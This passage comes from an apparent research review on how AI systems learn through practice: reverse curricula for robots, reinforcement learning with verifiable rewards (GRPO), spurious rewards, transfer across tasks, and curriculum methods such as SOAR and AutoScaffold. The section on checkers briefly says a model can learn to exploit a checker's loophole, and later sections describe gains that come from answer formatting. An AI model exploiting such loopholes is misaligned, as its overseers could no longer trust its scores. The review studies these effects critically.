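More computing power also made the choice of starting positions less important. With 16 simulations running in parallel, choosing positions evenly from the whole range often gave low success rates, and the agent never learned to stack cubes. Choosing more positions near the recorded one improved results substantially. With 1,024 simulations, the choice made much less difference.

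A reverse curriculum has to reset the robot and every object to a half-finished stage of the task before each attempt. This is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in a real room, so Choi and colleagues limit the method to simulation. A real robot would then have to use the policy trained there.

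## Do language models carry what they practice over to other problems?

A language model is easier to train through practice than a robot, because its trainers can pose a problem as often as they like and a program can often check the answers. Many models therefore practice on exercises, puzzles and games with checkable answers. The match consists of users' requests and problems the model has never seen. For many requests, such as writing a tactful email, nobody can write a reliable checker, so practice on checkable problems helps with them only if what the model learned carries over.

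Most published tests of whether practice carries over to other problems use small open models from 2024 and 2025. Current models score far higher, so the results are mainly useful for comparing training methods.

### How a checker turns answers into training

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The language model is the policy, and each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Training repeats four steps.

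1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own reasoning.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers become less likely.

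The checker scores only the result, not the reasoning. Reasoning that often leads to correct results still becomes more common, because it is part of the text that earns the reward. If the checker has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit that instead.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version of this method, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

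Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Practice problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always.

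### Gains from random rewards

The simplest kind of transfer is from one set of mathematics problems to another. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training. The researchers then replaced the correct reward with increasingly poor ones.

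| What earned a reward in practice | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the 29-point gain that correct rewards did, even though a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right. An experimenter who ran only the version with correct rewards would probably have credited the whole gain to what those rewards taught. Rajendran and colleagues also tested a random practice reward in Pong and Pac-Man, but there the learned reward did much better than the random one.

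Random rewards did not help most other models. Llama and OLMo2 models changed little or got worse, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. The gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data had been collected, correct rewards clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

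Shao and colleagues found one habit that explains part of the gain. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by almost 22 points, so the habit helps only a model that is already good at it.

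It is less obvious why a coin toss would strengthen any habit, since good and bad rewards should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far GRPO can move a token's probability using one batch of answers. For each token, GRPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the answer's advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

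Suppose ε is 0.2. When ρ is above 1.2, only negative advantages affect the token's probability, pushing it down, and when ρ is below 0.8, only positive ones do, pushing it up. A token that starts at 5% is therefore pushed back down above 6% and back up below 4%. A token that starts at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, so only the lower limit applies and the net push is upward. Random rewards can therefore make the model's most likely choices even more likely. Without clipping, some training runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

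### Memory, strength or a low starting score?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the Qwen models had already seen the test. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem from a test published in May 2025.

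Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

But memory can't explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, even though it rarely used code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation and emphasizes the model's strength. Random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

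Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after the model had started on a more selective mix of data. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from what each model could already do when practice began.

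In another test, they replaced every practice question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and finish with a number. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

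The best run is a misleading measure of what random rewards can do, because identifying it requires a test with correct answers. Mao and colleagues' average gains are much smaller than their best ones. Wu and colleagues also found that random rewards work erratically, so the two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

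Much of the apparent gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in 2025 that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it. That seems a fair minimum for claiming that practice taught a model to reason, and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards does not clearly meet it.

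### From games to mathematics

Practice on games is a harder test of transfer, because the model never sees a mathematics problem. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The reward depended only on whether the model won, lost or drew. Because one network played both sides, the opponent improved at the same rate as the player.

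They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained copies of each model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example text. The examples came from 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Average before practice | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
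| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the other two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. This suggests that much of the benefit of practicing games came from substituting for ordinary instruction training. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its games on average, the model that had practiced all three games won 59.5%, and an instruction-trained model without this practice won 57.6%.

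The games may also have taught the models where to put an answer. Many mathematics tests take the answer from inside the typesetting command \boxed{}, and the models used the same command for their moves in the games. In a failed training run, a model stopped reasoning and wrote little more than \boxed{bet}. Imitating games would teach this format too, so the 4.8 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained from self-play beyond its gain from imitation are better evidence of transfer than the full 10.5.

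Liu and colleagues also looked for habits that games and mathematics share. They used GPT-4.1 to label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions from different stages of training. By the end of training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it. We can't tell from the labels whether the games taught the models these habits or only made the models use them more often.

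Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced smaller gains than self-play, and training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains don't come from spurious rewards. But better play still earns higher rewards against a random opponent, so a closer control would keep the same games and assign the rewards at random.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran such a control in *Play to Generalize* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. It practiced Snake by naming the best and worst next moves on a 10-by-10 board. The table shows average scores on three kinds of visual problem. One of these, CLEVR+, consists of counting and arithmetic questions about pictures of simple 3D objects.

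| Practice on Snake | Mathematics | CLEVR+ | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Rewards for correct moves | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| Rewards for matching random moves | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| Imitating correct moves | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |

Here the correct reward did teach the model something, because random labels produced almost none of the gain. However, the evidence for the title's claim about learning to reason through play comes largely from pictures of objects. CLEVR+ accounts for about 70% of the total gain across the three columns, and mathematics for about 4%. Adding a second game, in which the model judged how far an object had rotated, raised the mathematics score to 50.6%.

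Xie and colleagues also compared their game-trained model with MM-Eureka, which had practiced on mathematics problems. The two scored almost the same on mathematics, at 50.6% and 50.1%. The game-trained model led by 28.7 points on geometry, but only because MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the model it was built from had scored 45.6%. MM-Eureka did slightly better than the game-trained model on the other test, so it had probably started writing answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

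### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether practice on mathematics helps language models with other problems. Using about 47,000 mathematics problems, they trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

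| Test | Before practice | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies became good at mathematics, but imitation badly damaged some other abilities. Reinforcement learning left them intact or improved them, probably because RLVR adjusts the model's own answers, while imitation pulls it toward another model's way of writing. When asked to write a resignation email, the imitation-trained copy repeatedly inserted "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a hard problem. Huan and colleagues measured how far each model's choice of words on IFEval diverged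 from the original model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for a second imitation-trained copy.

They also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models trained by other groups. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry the improvement over to other areas. Those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence, although it covers only one base model.

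Some of the scores are suspiciously low. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a model that guessed should score much higher than 10.7%. The base model may have known more than its score suggests but failed to format its answers properly. In that case, part of the large gain in planning came from learning the answer format. The 2.3% on HaluEval may exaggerate the damage from imitation for the same reason.

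After practice on mathematics, models often score higher on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. But the grading program may count only answers written inside \boxed{}. On one science question in *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), the base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but such a program would mark only the trained model correct. The paper measured how large this effect can be.

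Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that recognized a stated answer in either form. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain was due to format. When other language models read a sample of the answers instead, that share was 77%. On the outputs for one science test, the result ranged from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on the scoring program.

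Format accounted for only about 2% of the gain in a larger pair with 32 billion parameters, whose base model already boxed its answers when asked to. The 82% shows that a large gain on an unrelated test can consist mostly of better formatting. It does not estimate the error in the developers' published results, because Lyu used prompts and combinations of tests and scoring programs that the developers had not used.

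Other work from 2026 reaches similarly cautious conclusions. Lyu cites a study by Hu and colleagues that found the benefits of this kind of training are largely limited to the subjects in the training data. In another study, Wang and Heckel first let every model, including the base models, adapt to the test format, and most of the difference between trained and base models then disappeared.

There is less evidence for agents that have to act over many steps. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) works out a game's rules from experience and uses them to plan. After training on Minesweeper, it improved over repeated attempts at Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, even though its weights no longer changed. An agent trained on Frozen Lake also improved at Minesweeper in this way. This suggests that practice can improve how an agent learns a new game, but the rising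 scores aren't enough to show it, because the same model without the earlier training might have learned just as quickly from its attempts.

### Practicing for a single problem

A system can avoid the question of broad transfer by practicing for one particular problem. Practice and the match then use the same checker and differ only in their problems. This approach works like a reverse curriculum, which starts a robot close to success.

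If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group of eight answers in 1,250 contains a success, and GRPO gets no training signal from the rest. If it solves an easier variant 20% of the time, about 83% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. Practice on the variant produces useful feedback almost immediately, and what the model learns may help it solve the original problem more often.

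Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies this idea to mathematical proofs, which it writes in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). It first practiced on general problems that another program had translated from ordinary mathematical language. According to Nature Asia (2025), there were 80 million of these problems.

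For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the question. It generates up to millions of variants of the target theorem and tries to prove them. Lean checks the attempts, and the system learns from the proofs that succeed. It then uses the improved network to search for more proofs, including a proof of the target. Proving a variant doesn't count as solving the problem, so an easy or badly chosen variant can't produce a false result, though it can waste time.

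Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the four. The score was equivalent to a silver medal, although some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. This was a landmark at the time, but later systems have gone well beyond olympiad problems. The score reflects the whole system, including its general training and search, so it doesn't measure how much the variants contributed.

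*LADDER* (2025) used a similar loop for integrals. A language model rewrites a hard integral as a tree of progressively simpler ones. For example, it might go from the integral of x²eˣ to that of xeˣ, then to that of eˣ. The model then practices on the whole tree by reinforcement learning.

The checker compares the model's answer with a numerical estimate, so it doesn't need the correct formula. Suppose the model outputs (x − 1)eˣ as the integral of xeˣ. Between 0 and 1, this formula gives 0 − (−1) = 1, and adding up the area under the curve numerically also gives 1. An answer of xeˣ would give about 2.72 and earn no reward.

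Practice on such trees raised a small Llama model from 1% to 82% on undergraduate integrals. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 73% on the qualifying test for MIT's integration contest. When it also practiced on variants of each test problem before answering, its score rose to 90%. This 17-point gain is the clearest evidence that practice aimed at a single problem helps, because the model had already received the general training.

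That extra practice uses a lot of computing power for each question, so the fairest comparison is with a model that uses the same amount for more attempts at the original problem. More attempts are enough if the model already succeeds occasionally and a checker can identify the correct attempt. Practicing on variants is more promising when the model almost never solves the original problem, provided it can solve some of the variants. In AlphaProof and *LADDER*, a language model proposes the variants, while systems such as SOAR also train the model that writes the problems.

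## How can a system choose its own practice tasks?

SOAR trains one copy of a language model to write practice problems for another copy. Other systems choose from tasks people supplied, or adjust the settings of a program that generates puzzles. All of them need a way to score possible practice tasks, and researchers have mostly used four kinds of score.

### Four ways to score a task

In the table, p is the agent's success rate on a practice task.

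| Signal | Score for a practice task | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty | p(1 − p) | The agent's current success rate |
| Learning progress | p now − p earlier | Its success rate at two different times |
| Regret | Best achievable return − agent's return | The return of the best policy, or an estimate |
| Measured improvement | Match score after practice − match score before | Results on match problems |

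Only measured improvement requires match data. A system can calculate the other three from practice alone, although it usually has to estimate the best achievable return.

Several formulas favor tasks of medium difficulty. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and justifies it as the chance of a success to learn from multiplied by the room left for improvement. For language models trained with GRPO, *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average size of an answer's advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)). *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones, 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. All three formulas are highest when p is one half.

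| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Average size of advantage | Chance that 8 answers are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 57% |

Each signal can favor useless practice. For example, if success depends on a coin toss, p stays at one half, so the task always gets the highest score for medium difficulty even though there is nothing to learn.

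Learning progress avoids this in the long run, but it is noisy. Suppose a robot succeeds at a skill half the time and never gets better. If it compares its last 10 attempts with the 10 before, it will measure an apparent gain of at least 20 percentage points about a quarter of the time. An agent could also repeatedly forget and relearn a skill, and each relearning would count as progress. Even real progress may be on a skill the match never requires.

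Regret can stay high on a task where the agent lacks the information it needs to do better. Measured improvement is the hardest to game because it uses the match itself, but results from a small sample of match problems can still be misleading. The score might rise by luck, or because practice taught the agent the answer format that the checker expects. A held-out test that uses the same checker can reveal a lucky score, but not a gain that comes from learning the format.

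### Choosing skills for the tasks ahead

Kumar and colleagues point out that if a robot spends its free time practicing whatever it does worst, it may be practicing a skill that it can't improve or that doesn't matter for the tasks it will get. Their method therefore has three steps.

1. **Estimate** the current success rate of each skill from recent attempts.
2. **Extrapolate** how much one more attempt at practicing the skill would raise that rate.
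3. **Situate** the gain by calculating how much it would raise success on the tasks people are likely to request.

The third step uses a planner that finds a sequence of skills for each task. If the skills in a plan have success rates c₁, c₂ and so on, the plan succeeds on the first try with probability c₁ × c₂ × …. The planner gives each skill a weight of −log c, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. The robot takes its expected tasks from the goals people have given it before, along with the situations in which it had to replan.

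Suppose 70% of requests require a kitchen robot to pick up a cup and pour, and the other 30% require it to pick up a cup and open a cupboard. It succeeds 80% of the time at picking up the cup, 90% at pouring and 50% at opening the cupboard. It can also try to throw the cup into the sink, which never works. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 62.4%. The predicted gains below are larger than one attempt would normally produce, to make the comparison clearer.

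| Skill to practice | Success rate now | Predicted rate after practice | Predicted overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 80% | 85% | 66.3% |
| Open the cupboard | 50% | 60% | 64.8% |
| Throw the cup into the sink | 0% | 0% | 62.4% |

A robot that practiced its weakest skill would keep throwing cups. One that followed learning progress would practice opening the cupboard. Kumar and colleagues' method would have the robot practice picking up the cup, because every request depends on that skill.

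Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot with an arm. In one task, it had to put a ball on a slanted table. The ball rolls off, so the solution was to put a ring on the rough half of the table first and then place the ball inside it. In the other task, it had to put two toys in a bin. The robot started with a library of skills and practiced only how to set their parameters, such as where to place the ring or how fast to sweep. They ran each experiment five times and tested the robot on three tasks per run.

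| Task | Before practice | After 120 skill executions | After 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the slanted table | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Toys in the bin | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Each run took between one and three hours. Kumar and colleagues ran only their own method on the real robot, so these results show that practice worked, but not that the method chose skills better than an alternative would. The evidence that it chose better comes from simulation, where it needed fewer attempts than seven alternatives in all three environments. Practicing the skill with the most expected progress did about as well as practicing the weakest skill, and both did worse than the full method.

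What the robot practiced also depended on its goals. In the simulated playroom, when the goal was to put both toys away, it practiced sweeping them into the bin 110 times on average and never dropping one in. When the goal was to put away a single toy, it practiced dropping 306 times and never sweeping.

The method relies on a lot of prior knowledge. People supplied the skills, a test of success for each one, and a description of when each can be used. The calculation also assumes that a skill is equally likely to succeed wherever the robot can start it, which isn't always true. For instance, a poor grip on the ring could make it harder to place.

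### Regret and unlearnable levels

Regret became a popular signal through research on unsupervised environment design, in which a program generates training environments, called levels, for an agent. If the program only tries to make the agent fail, it can build a maze with no way out. Such a maze has zero regret, because even the best policy can't solve it.

The best policy is usually unknown, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) trains a second agent for comparison. The program earns reward for levels where the second agent does better than the first. As the first agent masters simple levels, the program has to make harder ones. If training reaches an equilibrium, the first agent's largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

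An agent can satisfy this guarantee and still perform badly on most levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left or right arm, and the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so the best it can average is 0, and its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes give 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret there is at most 0.9. The program will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, even if the agent still can't solve ordinary mazes.

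Beukman and colleagues address this by holding the agent's behavior fixed in the situations that arise in the highest-regret levels, then looking for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and repeating. This keeps the original guarantee and lets the agent improve on the other levels, as long as it can tell them apart from the highest-regret ones. Switching to levels of medium difficulty would not solve the problem, because an agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which also maximizes p(1 − p).

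In practice, bad estimates of regret may be a bigger problem. One common estimate is the agent's best return so far on a level minus the return it currently expects. Rutherford and colleagues checked this estimate on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task and found no correlation with p(1 − p). The estimate was slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its own returns poorly because it sees little of its surroundings.

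Rutherford and colleagues instead run the agent on thousands of random levels, keep those with the highest p(1 − p), and train on a mixture of these and new random levels. This method did better than the regret-based methods in four environments, including on the levels each agent found hardest. The extra test runs took little time because the simulators were fast, but they would be slow on a real robot. Regret itself worked well where the researchers could calculate it exactly.

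*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts p(1 − p). *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a better estimate of regret that identifies more of the challenging levels. Its full method consistently outperformed earlier ones, especially in large environments.

### SOAR: a teacher that earns the student's gains

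*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a system that trains a teacher model to write practice problems for a learner. The teacher gets a grounded reward, which equals the learner's measured improvement on match problems.

The match consisted of problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. Sundaram and colleagues found 719 of these in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 1,428 in a similar collection called HARP. They used half for training and held out the other half for testing. The teacher and the student both start as copies of the same model, and each round of training has five steps.

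1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems, each with an answer. It never sees the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems.
4. The teacher's reward for a set is the average accuracy of the four copies minus the student's accuracy before practice.
5. The teacher learns to write more problems like those in the better sets, and the student returns to its starting point.

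If the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, an improved student becomes the new starting point, and the teacher then has to help a stronger student. One percentage point on 64 problems is less than one extra correct answer, which is why the reward is averaged over four copies.

This is bilevel optimization without a meta-gradient, like the black-box reward searches described earlier.

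Sundaram and colleagues tested the problems on fresh students that had not helped select them. They collected the problem sets that had led to a new starting point, between 128 and 256 problems per run, and trained the fresh students on these and the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts, except in the first column, which shows single-attempt scores for MATH.

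| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | HARP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 0.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems only, four times the sampling | 1.4 | 12.4 | – |
| Hard problems and problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0 | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's problems | 1.7 | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
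| Hard problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 2.7 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

With 32 attempts, SOAR's problems raised the score over direct training by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (4.1 if calculated from the rounded scores). They also helped on OlympiadBench, which SOAR had not trained on. The score there was 6.9% with direct training, 10.6% with problems developed for MATH, and 12.0% with problems developed for HARP.

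The original model could solve some of the hard problems, including 7.5% of the MATH ones when given 32 new attempts at each. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has about a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. SOAR made rare successes more common, but the student still solved only 1.7% of the problems with one attempt at each.

Two comparisons partly test whether the same computing power could have achieved this without a teacher. Sampling four times as many answers during direct training added only 2.8 points, and direct training for longer eventually lowered the score. However, neither comparison used as much computing as SOAR. Each SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48–60 hours, or roughly 1,500–1,900 GPU-hours, while training one fresh student took about 96 GPU-hours. SOAR therefore used 16 to 20 times as much computing as a normal direct run, so sampling four times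 as many answers is a useful control but doesn't match SOAR's computing.

Using SOAR is easier to justify if no suitable easier problems exist. On MATH, 128 ordinary problems chosen at random worked at least as well as SOAR's, and on HARP they worked about equally well.

### When the teacher earns reward for difficulty alone

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers without match data. For each problem, the teacher's reward was 1 − p if the student solved it at least once in 32 attempts, and 0 otherwise. Some teachers wrote very effective problems, but one collapsed, and students trained on its problems made little or no progress on any of the three collections.

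These teachers' problems had also become much more alike. A diversity score that roughly counts the distinct kinds of problem in a set of 128 was 10.8 for their problems, 28.3 for SOAR's collected problems and 34.9 for the original model's. Three teachers are too few to estimate how often collapse happens. Their reward was also highest when the student almost always failed, whereas p(1 − p) is highest at medium difficulty, so a teacher rewarded for medium difficulty might have behaved differently.

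Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of SOAR's useful problems had fully correct answers. About 65% were well posed, meaning complete and solvable. One problem was to find "the value of x" in a function, with no equation to solve, and the answer given was 2. The teachers rewarded for difficulty wrote correct answers 55.5% of the time, but their problems helped less.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure of the questions matters more than whether the answers are correct. Wrong answers clearly don't make a problem set useless, but the sets also differed in variety and clarity, so the comparison can't show how much correctness matters. A direct test would correct the answers in SOAR's problems and train new students on each version.

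We also don't know how much of the 9.3-point gain came from training the teacher. Problems from the untrained model sometimes helped students just as much, and training the teacher mainly made good results more reliable. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself. Sundaram and colleagues used only a 3-billion-parameter model, so larger models may not gain as much.

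### Adjusting the difficulty of generated puzzles

The reward that led to a collapse in SOAR's comparison works much better when a program guarantees valid problems. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use puzzle generators with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question. If a model solves a problem in s of n attempts, they define its regret as

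1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0.

This is the same formula used for the teachers rewarded for difficulty. One success counts as proof that a perfect score is achievable, so with eight attempts, a problem solved once has a regret of 0.875 and a problem solved four times has a regret of 0.5. But here the system can choose only the generator's settings, so it can't write an ambiguous question or a wrong answer. That may be why the same signal is safer.

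The system keeps a pool of settings and practices most often on those with high average regret. It also creates new settings by slightly changing existing ones, mainly when the model solves some of the problems but not nearly all. After 500 training steps on dice problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71.8% of test problems from settings it had not trained on. The best of the other methods reached 33.3%.

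Faro and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Method on dice problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed pool, settings chosen at random | 31.9% |
| Fixed pool, settings chosen by regret | 31.2% |
| Choice by regret, plus random new settings | 33.5% |
| Choice by regret, plus small changes to existing settings | 62.5% |
| Full system | 71.8% |

Choosing problems by regret did not help when the pool was fixed. Most of the gain came from creating slightly different problems as the model improved. On three other kinds of puzzle, the full system led the best alternative by only about 4 to 6 points after 200 training steps, so the dice result is unusually large. The method also works only where a program can generate and check the problems.

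Results from Chen and colleagues also suggest limited gains from choosing within a fixed pool. Their system groups problems by difficulty and keeps a running average of the size of the advantages in each group. It picks groups with higher averages more often. On harder versions of three puzzles, it beat random choice in four of six comparisons. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 10%, which is a relative gain of 33% but less than one extra problem.

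Choosing tasks adaptively can also make training less stable. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the learner's experience comes from the chosen tasks and its results then determine the next ones, so the training problem keeps changing.

### Hints that come and go

A trainer can add a hint to a task that is too hard instead of replacing it. For the equation x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0, the hint might be to substitute t = x², which leaves the student to solve a quadratic and recover x. A good hint produces a mix of right and wrong answers, as an easier variant would, but the student also has to learn to solve the problem without the hint.

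In Zhang and colleagues' system, AutoScaffold, GPT-5.5 acts as a teacher for much smaller models. Every ten training steps, the teacher reads records of the student's attempts, looks for common mistakes and writes or revises hints. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the student often put away only one of two objects, so the teacher added a strategy for finding the second. The system then tries each new general hint on tasks set aside from training. The teacher compares the results with those from the old hint and from no hint before deciding what to keep.

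For each type of task, at most half of the groups of attempts include these general hints, so the student also practices without them. The teacher starts withdrawing a hint once the student succeeds more than half the time on its own. The students get no hints in the final tests.

In all four areas tested, the trained students, working without hints, did better than students trained by the same reinforcement learning method alone. The gain was 7.2 points on ALFWorld, 4.0 on questions that require a search tool, and 3.0 on writing correct programs for GPUs. On mathematics, it was 1.4 points for one model and 2.0 for another. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs.

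Poorly managed hints could be worse than none, as variations on the ALFWorld experiment showed.

| Training on ALFWorld | Success without hints |
|---|---|
| AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 86.7% |
| Teacher sees only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| No trial of new hints before use | 79.8% |
| Fixed set of hints from an earlier system | 78.6% |

Showing the general hints in every attempt also led to a lower score than training without hints, probably because a student that always has help never has to learn the task without it.

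Unlike SOAR's teacher, GPT-5.5 is far more capable than its students, which have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the gain must come from the strategies it supplies, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could write equally good hints for itself. The trials of new hints measure the student's success with the hint present, so the teacher has to judge from later training how much the student learns from it.

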